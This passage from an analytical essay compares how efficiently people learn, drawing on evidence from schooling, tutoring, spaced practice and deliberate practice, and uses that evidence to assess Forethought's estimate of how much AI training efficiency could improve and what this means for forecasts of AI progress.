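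Changes in schooling laws provide better evidence. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, at different times in different areas. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports that, among over 100,000 Norwegian men, IQ scores at about age 19 were 3.7 points higher for each extra year of schooling. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease* used genetic variants linked to longer schooling and estimated a gain of 2.4 points (0.16 standard deviations) per year.

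A year of school probably raises IQ by a few points. If every extra year added the 2.1 points estimated from changes in compulsory schooling laws, another nine years' worth of lessons would add about 19 points. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study that had tested whether the gains add up, and they thought the benefit of each extra year might shrink.

One of the studies they describe tested over 12,000 Israeli children aged about 10 to 12 and found that a year of school raised test scores about twice as much as a year of age did. A child is awake for about 5,200 hours a year and in lessons for about 850, so an hour of school raised scores more than ten times as much as an hour outside it. These tests favour what schools teach and would miss most of what children learn about people and places. For the skills they measure, though, the result supports the view that more of a child's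 time could go to useful material.

### Bloom's two sigmas

In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom claimed that a personal tutor could raise a student's results by two standard deviations, or "two sigmas", enough to take an average student to the 98th percentile. Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* traces the claim to experiments by two of Bloom's doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They randomly assigned children to ordinary lessons or a tutor for three weeks. Fourth- and fifth-graders learned probability, and eighth-graders learned map-making. The tutored children scored about two standard deviations higher on the final test.

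But the tutored children also received corrections and took another quiz whenever they did badly on a weekly quiz, which added about an hour of teaching a week. A third group had ordinary lessons with the same kind of corrections and retests, a method called mastery learning, and scored 1.1 standard deviations above children who had only ordinary lessons. The extra quizzes and feedback may explain about half of the two sigmas. The tests also covered only what the children had just learned, in subjects that were new to them, which makes large effects easier to achieve.

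Later results are much smaller. Education Next cites a 1982 review of 65 studies with an average effect of 0.33 standard deviations. The effect was 0.84 on tests the researchers had written and 0.27 on broader standardised tests. A 2020 review of 96 randomised trials found an average of 0.37, and no trial reached two standard deviations. The handbook of AEFP, an association of education-policy researchers, reports an effect of about 0.29 from an analysis of 96 trials.

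Large programmes do worse still. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, analysed 282 randomised trials. In trials that resembled large American programmes and used standardised tests, the effects were a third to a half as large as in the full set. A Nashville programme for nearly 7,000 students produced modest gains in reading and none in mathematics, according to CommonWealth Beacon's *Tutoring effectiveness decreases as programs grow in size*. A school system that needs thousands of tutors can't choose or train them as carefully as a small experiment can.

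AI tutors might avoid that problem, because a company can copy a good one at little cost. In a trial at Harvard, Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) had 194 physics students learn one topic from an AI tutor at home and another in a lively, well-taught class. The students scored 0.7 to 1.3 standard deviations higher after the AI lessons, which typically took them 49 minutes instead of an hour. Each test covered a single lesson and came straight after it, so this evidence is more like Bloom's than like a year of standardised tests.

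Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested how students performed without AI after using it to practise mathematics. During practice, they gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students an ordinary chatbot, a version that offered hints designed by teachers, or no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but on a later exam taken without AI, its users scored 17% lower than students who had practised without AI. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127% and made no significant difference to exam scores. Some students had evidently used the chatbot to get answers instead of learning how to solve the problems.

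Software can also help human tutors. In a trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 children, Rose Wang and colleagues (2024) gave a random half of the tutors suggestions from a language model. Those tutors' students were four percentage points more likely to master a topic. All three trials used models from 2025 or earlier, and they give little evidence about what several years with a much better tutor would do.

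### Spreading practice out

Changing when students practise can also help them learn more without extra teaching. Nicholas Cepeda and colleagues (2006) reviewed 254 studies with more than 14,000 participants. On average, people recalled 47% of the material when they spread their study over separate sessions and 37% when they studied it all at once.

The best gap between study sessions depends on how long people need to remember the material. In a later experiment, Cepeda and colleagues (2008) taught obscure facts to over 1,350 people, had them review the facts up to three and a half months later, and tested them up to a year after that. The best gap was 20% to 40% of the delay between review and test when that delay was a week, but only 5% to 10% when it was a year.

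Doug Rohrer and colleagues (2020) tried something similar in 54 mathematics classes with 787 students. All the classes worked through the same problems over four months, but half had different kinds of problems mixed together, which also spread out the practice of each kind. On a surprise test a month later, these students got 61% right and the others got 38%. That is a large improvement from reordering the exercises, although the mixed exercises took longer. The result suggests that ordinary schooling wastes a good deal of practice.

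### How many attempts it takes

Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues (2023) measured how quickly students learn individual skills, using 1.3 million answers that software had recorded from nearly 7,000 students. The 27 datasets came from courses in mathematics, science and languages. A typical student got 65% of questions right on the first attempt at a skill and needed about seven practice attempts to reach 80%.

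Students differed widely in how much they knew at the start, but much less in how quickly they improved. A student at the 25th percentile of initial knowledge needed about 13 attempts to reach 80%, while one at the 75th needed four. For learning rate, the corresponding figures were eight and seven. Koedinger and colleagues called this similarity in learning rates an "astonishing regularity" and concluded that students fall behind mostly because they start with less knowledge.

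Other teams have found the same pattern. *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”* (Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, 2024) reports it in 821,890 answers from over 15,000 geometry students, though the researchers work for the company that makes the software. *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues, 2026) reports it in 366,000 answers from another platform. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* reports that students with weak mathematics in a chemistry course at two-year colleges started behind but learned almost as quickly as the rest.

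However, the regularity may come partly from the method. Koedinger and colleagues fitted a straight line to each student's progress, but practice usually helps most at first. In *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education*, pupils in Chinese schools got 66% right on their first attempt at a musical pitch, 70% on their fifth and only 73% on their thirtieth. A line through 30 attempts will therefore be flatter than one through the first five, even for the same student. Many programs also move students on once they master a skill, so fast learners leave shorter records than slow ones.

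Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, repeated the analysis on 20 of the datasets using only the first ten attempts at each skill. Differences in initial knowledge stayed about the same, but the spread of learning rates grew by a median of 118%. Combined, their median figures imply that a student one standard deviation above the average learns about 1.8 times as fast as one a standard deviation below it in the full data, and about 2.5 times as fast in the shortened data. By either calculation, students' learning rates are less similar than the difference of one attempt suggests.

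Skycak objects in *Critique of Paper* that the method also leaves out whatever students learn from the explanation before the first problem. One student might understand the explanation at once and need two problems, while another learns little from it and needs ten, yet both could appear to improve at the same rate.

These studies help estimate how much teaching could improve. If a typical skill takes seven attempts to learn, a teacher who enabled students to learn it in one would cut the practice by a factor of seven. To save much more, the teacher would have to find skills that students didn't need to practise at all.

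### From standard deviations to hours

We can't directly compare these results with Forethought's orders of magnitude. The results are in standard deviations, which measure how spread out students' test scores are, while training efficiency compares the resources that two methods need to reach the same level. To convert one into the other, we have to know how quickly scores rise with study.

The same effect represents far more months of progress in older students. Carolyn Hill and colleagues (2008) found that American children's reading scores rise by about 1.5 standard deviations between kindergarten and first grade, but by only 0.06 in the last year of high school. An effect of 0.37 standard deviations therefore equals about three months of progress at age six and more than six years at seventeen. The difference arises because reading scores rise so little at seventeen, not because the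 older student learns 25 times as much from a tutor.

Mathematics in the middle of secondary school makes a more reasonable example. Education Next equates two standard deviations with roughly five years of learning at this age, or 0.4 a year. Suppose a student has 150 hours of mathematics lessons a year, and a school adds 50 hours with a tutor. If tutoring raises the result by 0.37 standard deviations, the student gains 0.77 in 200 hours. Lessons alone would take

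150 × 0.77/0.4 ≈ 289 hours

to achieve the same, so the tutor has saved 89 hours, and the student has learned 1.4 times as efficiently. The table repeats the calculation for a weaker effect, of the sort a large programme might have, and for Bloom's two sigmas:

| Effect of tutoring (standard deviations) | Hours with a tutor | Hours of lessons for the same progress | Gain in efficiency | Orders of magnitude |
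|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 200 | 206 | 1.03 times | 0.01 |
| 0.37 | 200 | 289 | 1.4 times | 0.16 |
| 2 | 200 | 900 | 4.5 times | 0.65 |

No trial has raised scores on a broad test by two standard deviations, and even that gain would be equivalent to cutting the student's study time by less than a factor of ten. The saving would be smaller if we also counted the tutor's time.

It also assumes that scores rise in a straight line with study time. If every tenfold increase in study instead raised a student's score by one standard deviation, a gain of two standard deviations would take 100 times as much study. If it raised the score by four standard deviations, the same gain would take only about three times as much. Nobody has measured how scores rise over such a wide range of study time, so the same result could support very different claims about efficiency.

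A better approach is to measure how long people take to reach the same standard. Marsha Lovett, Oded Meyer and Candace Thille (2008) taught a statistics course at Carnegie Mellon University with software that gave immediate feedback and showed the teacher what students had misunderstood. A small group of volunteers finished in half a semester and did at least as well as students who took the full semester. William Bowen and colleagues (2014) tested a version of the course in a randomised trial with 605 students on six campuses. Those who took it learned as much as students in ordinary classes and spent about a quarter less time.

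The most impressive case is a digital tutor that the American defence research agency DARPA built to train navy computer technicians. J. D. Fletcher and John Morrison (2012) compared 12 sailors who had trained with it for 16 weeks, 12 who had taken a 35-week classroom course, and 12 technicians with an average of about nine years' experience. The sailors trained by the tutor did best at repairing faulty networks and on a written test, after less than half the training time of the classroom group. Their advantage over the experienced technicians is harder to interpret, because much of the technicians' work over those years would have taught them nothing new. The technicians are a good example of people who were undertrained in content, and the comparison shows how much a well-chosen course can make up for.

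### How many hours a day are useful

Adding hours of study helps less if people learn less in each hour. Alan Baddeley and D. J. A. Longman (1978) taught British postmen to type on different schedules. Those who practised for one hour a day learned the keyboard in about 35 hours, while those who practised for four hours a day needed about 50. The second group still finished sooner, in 12 or 13 days instead of 35, so quadrupling the daily practice cut the number of days by a factor of about 2.8.

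Fatigue has only a small effect on test scores during an ordinary school day. Hans Henrik Sievertsen and colleagues (2016) analysed about two million test results from Danish schools. Scores fell by about 0.9% of a standard deviation for each hour later in the day, and a break of 20 to 30 minutes more than made up for an hour's decline. Students who have four or five hours of lessons a day could probably manage somewhat more, but the study can't show how they would do after twelve hours.

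Students who take the extra hours from sleep risk doing worse in school. Cari Gillen-O'Neel and colleagues (2013) asked 535 students in Los Angeles to keep diaries for two weeks in each of three school years. When students gave up sleep to study more than usual, they were more likely to have trouble understanding a lesson or to do badly on a test the next day.

Sleep also seems to strengthen memories, a process called consolidation. Matthew Walker and colleagues (2002) taught people to tap a sequence of keys and found that they were about 20% faster after a night's sleep, but no faster after the same number of hours awake. Timothy Rickard and colleagues (2008) argued that much of this gain was recovery from fatigue at the end of the first session. When they spread the practice out to reduce fatigue, the gain disappeared. Sleep may do more to protect what people have learned than to improve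 it, but on either explanation, people can't keep learning at full speed without rest.

The need to space out reviews also limits how fast someone can learn a subject. If a review works best after several weeks, a student who finishes the subject in a few days will forget more of it. Students can study other subjects between reviews, so spacing limits how much they can learn in total less than it limits their speed in any one subject.

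### Very large amounts of practice, and very little care

Studies of musicians come closest to testing how much thousands of hours of practice can teach. Anders Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer (1993) studied 30 violin students at a Berlin academy. By the age of 18, the best had practised alone for about 7,400 hours, nearly as long as an OECD student spends in compulsory lessons, while students training to be music teachers had practised for about 3,400. Ericsson and colleagues thought that deliberate practice, meaning exercises designed to correct particular weaknesses, was crucial. Even the best students practised for only about three and a half hours a day, and they napped more than the future teachers.

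Practice explains less of the difference between people than this suggests. Brooke Macnamara and colleagues (2014) combined 88 studies and found that deliberate practice accounted for 26% of the variation in performance in games, 21% in music and 4% in education. Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli (2007) asked 104 Argentine chess players about their training. Those who became masters needed about 11,000 hours on average, but one took about 3,000 and another over 23,000. This eightfold difference is much larger than the differences between students in Koedinger's data, perhaps because a whole career includes choosing what to study as well as practising it.

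Practice can improve a narrow skill about tenfold. Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon (1980) had a student practise remembering spoken digits for about 230 hours. The longest list he could repeat grew from seven digits to 79, but he could still remember only about six letters. He had learned to remember groups of digits as running times and dates, which didn't help with letters.

At the other extreme, too little early care does lasting harm. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project studied 136 Romanian children living in institutions, where a few staff looked after many babies, and randomly assigned half of them to foster families when they were between 6 and 31 months old. Charles Nelson and colleagues (2007) reported that at four and a half, the fostered children had an average IQ of 81 and the others 73. Children from the same city who had never lived in an institution averaged 109.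 Children placed earlier generally did better, especially those placed before the age of two.

Because the assignment was random, the eight-point gap is good evidence that care made the difference. The much larger gap with children who had always lived in families may also reflect differences in health and background. The experiment supports the view that unstructured early learning is valuable, because these children had missed conversation, play and affection rather than lessons. But it can't show how much a child in an ordinary family would gain from extra training, because the first few hours of conversation a day may matter far more than the next few.

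### Training that no one has tried

No experiment has given randomly chosen children expert teaching throughout childhood. Bloom's evidence came from three weeks of instruction, and most tutoring trials provide a few hours a week for a year or less. Benefits that build up slowly, such as learning to read well enough to teach oneself, could be much larger after ten years, but they could also fade, as the gains from many preschool programmes do.

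László Polgár, a Hungarian psychologist who believed that early training could produce genius, taught his three daughters at home and had them play chess for hours a day. All three became outstanding players. Susan and Judit became grandmasters, and Judit rose to eighth in the world. The training almost certainly mattered, but the sisters also shared genes and there was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much the training contributed.

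Ayako Sakakibara (2014) had 24 Japanese children aged two to six practise identifying piano chords for a few minutes, several times a day. Two dropped out, and the other 22 all acquired absolute pitch, the ability to name a note without hearing another for comparison. Very few adults have it, and those who try to learn it rarely succeed fully. Short daily exercises at the right age can therefore teach something that an ordinary upbringing almost never does. Nobody knows how many other abilities are like this, or whether any of them would help with mathematics or science.

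It is also unclear how the improvements would combine. Suppose a school tripled the hours of attentive study and taught each topic in half the time. If the gains multiplied, its students would learn six times as much, but students tired by the extra hours might not benefit from the faster lessons. A hundredfold gain across a whole education would need a further factor of about 17. Leaving out unnecessary subjects could provide that factor for a single profession, but the school would need to know when a child was five which profession the child would enter and what it would require.

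## What the answer changes in estimates of future AI progress

The limits on schooling don't apply directly to machines, because a school has to teach each brain separately, whereas an AI developer can redesign the learner and copy the result. Forethought's estimate is about how far such changes could go.

### From GPT-6 to the human brain

Forethought first compares a future AI system with a person, then adds the improvements it thinks possible beyond the brain. If the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a person uses 10²⁴ FLOP in 10⁹ seconds, or roughly thirty years. For the machine, Forethought assumed that "GPT-6" would exceed GPT-4 by the same factor as GPT-4 had exceeded GPT-2, which gave 10²⁹ FLOP. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, then

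10²⁹ / 10²⁴ = 10⁵

and AI software could gain at least five orders of magnitude in training efficiency just by matching human learning.

Both numbers are uncertain. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimated that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would probably be enough to match the brain. At those rates, a lifetime would take between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP, and the gap would be three to seven orders of magnitude.

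The trend behind the figure of 10²⁹ has also stopped. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each GPT model used to need about 100 times as much computation as the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the trend. But it used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* predicted that the next flagship model would probably use more again.

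OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there is no published estimate of its training computation. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's size either. The best clue is the number of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. In PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman calls Astra's training the company's first run on more than 100,000 of them. If each GPU performed 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second for 100 days, the total would be about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The speed and duration are guesses, but together they would have to be too low by a factor of about 100 for the total to reach 10²⁹.

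A run of 10²⁹ FLOP may still happen. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that chip supply could allow runs between 10²⁹ and 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP by the end of the decade. In its August paper, Forethought no longer relied on GPT-6 and instead assumed 10²⁸ FLOP for the first AI system able to do all AI research by itself, which leaves a gap of four orders of magnitude, with a range of two to six.

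### Beyond the brain

An early version of the estimate added about eight orders of magnitude for improvements beyond the brain, the midpoint of a range from 4 to 12, and reached a total of 13. The current version has a range of 4 to 10, whose midpoint of seven brings the total to twelve. Forethought's August paper divides the improvements into seven parts:

| Improvement | Gain in training efficiency | Orders of magnitude |
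|---|---|---|
| Enough data for the number of synapses | 10 to 100,000 times | 1 to 5 |
| More data relevant to the skill | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 times | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Fewer physical constraints on the algorithm | 3 to 100 times | 0.5 to 2 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times | 0.5 to 1.5 |
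| Better coordination between minds | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Total | | 4 to 14 |

The brain's physical constraints include slow signals between distant regions and synapses that can change only in response to their immediate surroundings. People also differ a good deal in ability, and Forethought thinks combining all the best mutations might raise intelligence by more than 100 IQ points. Copies of an AI system could coordinate better than people do because they could exchange their internal states directly instead of having to put their thoughts into words.

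The paper first gave the upper total as 12, but a reader added up the parts and got 14. Davidson corrected the sum but kept 10 as the upper limit in the model, because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap.

Undertraining for size is the largest part, at three of the nine orders of magnitude if we take the midpoint of every range. The other parts add up to between 3 and 9. Without undertraining, the overall estimate would fall from twelve to about eleven if we kept the other parts in full, or to just under ten if we reduced their upper total in the same proportion as Forethought did. Most of the estimate would therefore remain even if the brain had the right amount of data for its size. But relevance and quality are also about the data people learn from, and together with undertraining they make up more than half of the nine.

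The value of the largest part depends heavily on how we count a person's data. Tamay Besiroglu calculated for the August paper that a compute-optimal network could match a brain with 10⁹ data points using 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation. The refitted Chinchilla formula from the fourth section gives almost the same answer, but the saving shrinks quickly as the count of data rises:

| Data points in a lifetime | What they count | Saving in computation | Orders of magnitude |
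|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁸ | Words heard and read | 260,000 times | 5.4 |
| 10⁹ | Seconds | 50,000 times | 4.7 |
| 10¹¹ | Language and a condensed account of the senses | 450 times | 2.7 |
| 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | Signals in the optic nerve | 1.5 times | 0.2 |

If we measure the brain's data by what the optic nerve carries, the brain has had less than a tenth of the data recommended for its size. Correcting this would save hardly any computation, because a network near the best balance between size and data loses little by being somewhat too large.

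The low counts have a different problem because they match the brain to too small a network. For a brain with 10⁹ data points, the formula gives a compute-optimal match of 290 million parameters trained on 7 billion tokens. OpenAI's GPT-2 was five times that size in 2019, and it fell far short of human ability. So the brain can't be following the transformers' law with the same constants, and with other constants the saving is unknown. This leaves little support for the top of Forethought's range of 10 to 100,000.

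The other ranges rest mostly on judgement. In the online discussion of Forethought's August paper, a critic asked about the gain from a fundamentally better algorithm, "Why not 300x, or 3 million?", and pointed out that the known physical limits hardly constrain the answer. Davidson agreed that this part was especially ungrounded and that a much wider range would be reasonable. He still thought the exercise was informative because it turned up several large improvements beyond the brain, when it could have turned up none.

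The energy efficiency of hardware has a firmer limit than the efficiency of learning. Landauer's principle, a physical law, sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, which allows at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. Forethought assumes ten erasures per FLOP and gets a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule for ordinary computing. Current chips manage about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, so they could improve by about 6.5 orders of magnitude before reaching that limit. No comparable law sets a minimum for the computation a learner needs.

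Past progress provides only a weak check on Forethought's estimate. The August paper acknowledges that gains of this size would far exceed any on record in AI. Epoch AI found that the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell by two orders of magnitude in three years, and it found no gains much larger than that at a fixed level of performance. But Forethought's estimate concerns how much better a system could become with the same computation. A reader suggested that there may be more room for that kind of progress and that nobody has measured it, and Davidson agreed. The same reader noted that the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that computers had more room to improve because they started out far worse than anything evolution had produced.

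### What a lower limit would do to the forecast

Forethought uses the distance to the limit to forecast a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster. Its model assumes that effective training computation, which combines hardware and software, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so it counts each tenfold increase as a year of recent progress. With six to sixteen such years left before the limit, Forethought gives a 57% chance that at least three years of progress will happen within a single year, and an 18% chance that at least ten will.

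The first of these results depends little on the exact upper limit on gains beyond the brain. When Davidson raised it from 10 orders of magnitude to 16, the chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one barely changed, while the chance of fitting in more than ten years rose by about ten percentage points. Removing the allowance for undertraining should also matter mostly for the extreme outcomes.

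The reason is how the model treats diminishing returns. Progress speeds up only while each doubling of total research effort produces more than one doubling of software. Forethought's median starting value is 1.2 doublings, and the model lowers this steadily to zero at the limit. The value falls below 1 a sixth of the way there, so progress stops accelerating after about 1.8 orders of magnitude if the limit is 11 away, and after about 1.3 if it is 8 away. Lowering the limit by three orders of magnitude would make the explosion smaller, but acceleration would end only half an order of magnitude sooner.

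### If a world model takes as long as it takes

Suppose that the reader in the Forethought discussion was right about early childhood, and that building a world model takes up a fraction f of all learning and can't be shortened. If the rest becomes s times as efficient, the overall gain is

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

which can never exceed 1/f, however large s becomes:

| Fraction that can't be shortened | Rest 10 times as efficient | Rest 100 times as efficient | Upper limit |
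|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 0.1 | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |

Computer engineers know this rule as Amdahl's law. It seems to rule out an estimate of seven orders of magnitude, which would require f to be less than one ten-millionth. A person is awake for 160,000 hours by the age of thirty, and all but about one minute of that time would have to be improvable. Even a gain of four orders of magnitude would require all but 16 hours to be improvable.

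However, the limit applies only to improvements that leave the early years as they are, such as better lessons and a better choice of subjects. These correspond to quality and relevance in Forethought's list, which add between 1 and 3.5 orders of magnitude. With f = 0.1 they could add at most one, so the upper total would fall from 14 to 11.5. A smaller network or a better learning algorithm would also reduce the compute needed for the early years, unless evolution has already found the best way to learn a world model. The evidence that it has is weak even for babies, and a machine doesn't have to grow from a genome or run on the energy a baby gets from food.

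A developer also has to pay for a machine's world model only once. Suppose a company wants 1,000 specialist systems, each of which would take one unit of computation to train from scratch. It spends 0.1 units on a world model and copies it into all of them, then trains each system in its specialism 100 times as efficiently as before. The cost per system is

0.1/1,000 + 0.9/100 = 0.0091

or 110 times less than before, compared with 9.2 times if every system had to learn its own world model. Companies already do something similar when they adapt one general language model to many tasks. People can't do this. A physicist and a violinist each had to learn separately that cups fall.

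Copying reduces the training needed for the second system but not the first. It works only if the new system can use the old one's parameters, so a developer who invents a better kind of network may have to train it from scratch. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers whether retraining would stop progress from accelerating. In the August paper's version of the model, developers use some of their software gains to shorten training instead of making the systems more capable. On a rough estimate, the pace of progress then doubles after six doublings of software instead of five, and the forecasts hardly change.

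A new system can also learn from an old one's output. In the Stanford experiments on limited text, a single small network trained partly on text generated by eight networks kept most of the benefit of using all eight. The fraction f therefore severely limits a person and the first machine of its kind, but limits later machines much less.

### Biological anchors

Forecasters used the brain to predict AI progress well before Forethought did. The best-known example is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, usually called "biological anchors". Cotra tried to estimate when a developer could afford to train an AI system capable of transforming the economy. In her main method, she assumed that such a system would do roughly as much computation per second as a brain, or somewhat more, and worked out how many parameters that implied. She then used scaling laws and learning theory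 to estimate how many data points a network of that size would need.

The amount of experience in each data point depended on the task. A network that predicts words gets feedback on each guess at once, but one that runs a business may get none for months. Cotra considered a range of delays and calculated the training computation for each. She also used two simpler anchors: the computation in a human lifetime (about 10²⁴ FLOP) and in the evolution of animals with nervous systems (about 10⁴¹ FLOP). She then projected chip prices, progress in algorithms and budgets to estimate when each total would become affordable. Her median date was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

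The main method based its number of parameters on the brain but its amount of data on artificial networks. Under the Chinchilla rule, which appeared two years later, 10¹⁴ parameters require 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens and about 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If the brain is undertrained for its size, this overestimates the computation needed, because a smaller network trained on the right amount of data could match the brain. Computation grows with the square of network size under the rule, so a network a hundredth as large would need 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, ten thousand times less. At the tenfold yearly growth that Forethought assumes, this would bring the estimated date forward by four years.

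That conclusion holds only if the brain's learning algorithm is no better than a transformer's. If people manage with little data because their algorithm is better, a machine without that algorithm can't manage with as little. The fact that people learn from few data points can therefore lower the estimate or leave it unchanged.

Biological anchors are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson's 2023 model of AI progress kept a similar estimate of training requirements as an input, but added the effect of AI systems that speed up research. As AI became more capable, forecasters could also measure its abilities instead of inferring them from brains. In 2025 Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measured how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes successfully in half of its attempts, and projected the trend. Such a projection needs no estimate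 of the brain's synapses or data, but it can't show where the trend will end, and Forethought still uses the brain to estimate that.

### Four conclusions from the same gap

Byrnes thinks much better learning algorithms exist, because the brain uses one. He expects AI as capable and as fast as a person to need only about one gaming GPU, even to learn everything from scratch. He bases this mainly on his views about what the brain computes and uses human data efficiency as supporting evidence. If he is right, governments couldn't control advanced AI by controlling large data centres.

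Data efficiency is poor evidence for such a small computer, because learning more from each example usually takes more computation. EfficientZero searches through imagined moves, and the Stanford team trained many networks on the same text. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining (2025) trains a model to write new documents related to the ones it has, then adds them to the training text. This produced up to 60% of the improvement that researchers got from 20 times as much original text, but training the writing model and generating the documents took extra computation. One exception appears in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), where a model first trained on 160 million tokens of artificial patterns, each following a hidden rule, and then learned language 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. This saves both data and computation, but not by orders of magnitude.

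A gaming GPU would also have too little memory. One with 32 gigabytes can hold about 64 billion parameters at four bits each, roughly 1,600 times fewer than the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses. Even at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it would take more than thirty years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. Byrnes could answer that the useful part of the brain's computation is much smaller than these figures. He points out that a physical model of a transistor can have 22 parameters, although in a computer the transistor only switches on and off.

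The writer who debated self-driving cars with Byrnes takes nearly the opposite view in a 2026 essay, arguing that most of the gap disappears after accounting for people's earlier experience, inherited assumptions and brain size. Familiar methods such as learned world models, replay of old experience and synthetic data could close most of the rest. If so, human-level AI might not need any exotic discovery, and large data centres would remain important because these methods usually need extra computation.

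A larger network would save less data than the essay suggests, at least under the Chinchilla formula. The writer compares the brain's 150 trillion synapses with a rumoured 10 trillion parameters in one of the largest models. Making a compute-optimal network fifteen times larger would cut the data it needs by less than a factor of four. The argument for size is stronger for cars, since the main computer in many Teslas has only 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at most. A small network trained on a huge amount of driving data would gain much more from extra parameters than a compute-optimal one would.

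A bigger difficulty is that the explanation has several parts of unknown size, and nobody has put them together. The obvious test is Byrnes's challenge to build a program that can learn to drive in 30 hours after a general upbringing. His opponent accepts that some ideas are still missing, particularly for world models that transfer to new situations, but attributes much of the delay to memory and cost. Yarrow Bouchard, another forum writer, agrees with Byrnes that something fundamental is missing, but concludes that human-level AI isn't close because nobody knows how to find the missing element.

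Patel thinks people are on a different scaling curve from AI models, because extra parameters can save only a limited amount of data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he suggests that AI companies have made little progress on data efficiency and have improved their models mostly by collecting more and better data. He notes that models with public parameters trail the best private ones by only about four months. Competitors can train on a private model's answers but can't copy its training tricks, so he thinks their quick catch-up shows that data matters more than the tricks. He also notes that a student may practise a textbook problem once or twice, while a common training method has a model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times.

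But Patel's comparison leaves out what a trained model can learn from its input, such as an unfamiliar notation from one example or a new programming tool from its manual. The omission is serious, though correcting it doesn't fully answer him, because a model normally loses what it learns this way when the session ends, whereas a person who learns a notation can build on it for years.

Jacob Cannell thinks total training computation is the right thing to look at, rather than data efficiency. In 2022 he ranked brains and artificial networks by this measure and argued that it alone predicts ability well, provided that the learner is reasonably efficient and its capacity is in proportion to its data. He estimated 10¹⁷ operations for a honey bee, 2 × 10²² for a raven, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 10²⁵ for a person. By his figures, the brain isn't undertrained, because it can store about 10¹⁵ bits and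 receives about 10¹⁶ in a lifetime. He gave a 75% chance of human-level general AI by 2032.

Cannell's argument depends heavily on the condition about efficiency. His own table includes the computers that once secured the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which had performed 5 × 10²⁸ operations and learned nothing. He chose the other examples because they were successful, so they can't show how often a large amount of computation produces little ability. GPT-4 is a harder test because it used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice his figure for a person, and in 2023 it still couldn't do many things that an ordinary adult can. It doesn't refute him, since his estimates are accurate only to about a factor of ten and he expected that new algorithms might be necessary. But if an algorithm can make that much difference, we can't settle the question from total computation alone.

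### When wasteful training pays

Patel thinks AI models need far more data than people do to learn, but he doesn't expect this to stop AI companies from making money. He imagines a person who had to read every public program on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, to become a competent programmer. Nobody would pay for that education, because the person would die before finishing it and could work on only one project at a time. A company can train a model on all that code at once, then run many copies and spread the cost over billions of sessions.

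This effect can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose it costs $200,000 to train a person for a profession and $1 billion to train a model, 5,000 times as much. If the person works 80,000 hours over a career, the training costs $2.50 per hour of work. If customers use the model for a billion hours, its training costs $1 per hour. The model's training is cheaper per hour than the person's if customers use the model for more than 400 million hours, about what 200,000 people work in a year.

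By the same calculation, data efficiency still matters for work that few people do. If the profession has only 100 members worldwide and the model does all their work for five years, that is about a million hours, and training costs $1,000 per hour. A company can reduce this cost by starting from a general model, but it still has to pay experts to teach the model each new skill. Training a model for a rare specialism or the habits of a single firm may therefore cost more than it earns.

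Other work changes too quickly for training to keep up. Patel thinks common office tasks are easy to train for in advance, but even software engineers regularly face problems unlike anything in the training data. He would bet on more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026, because he expects AI to make their work more valuable. His prediction is about the whole profession, so it could be right even if AI takes over most of engineers' current tasks.

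Robotics has the opposite problem, with an enormous market but expensive data. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, according to Patel, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work by themselves. A company can spread the cost of collecting more data over many robots, but it has to collect the data first.

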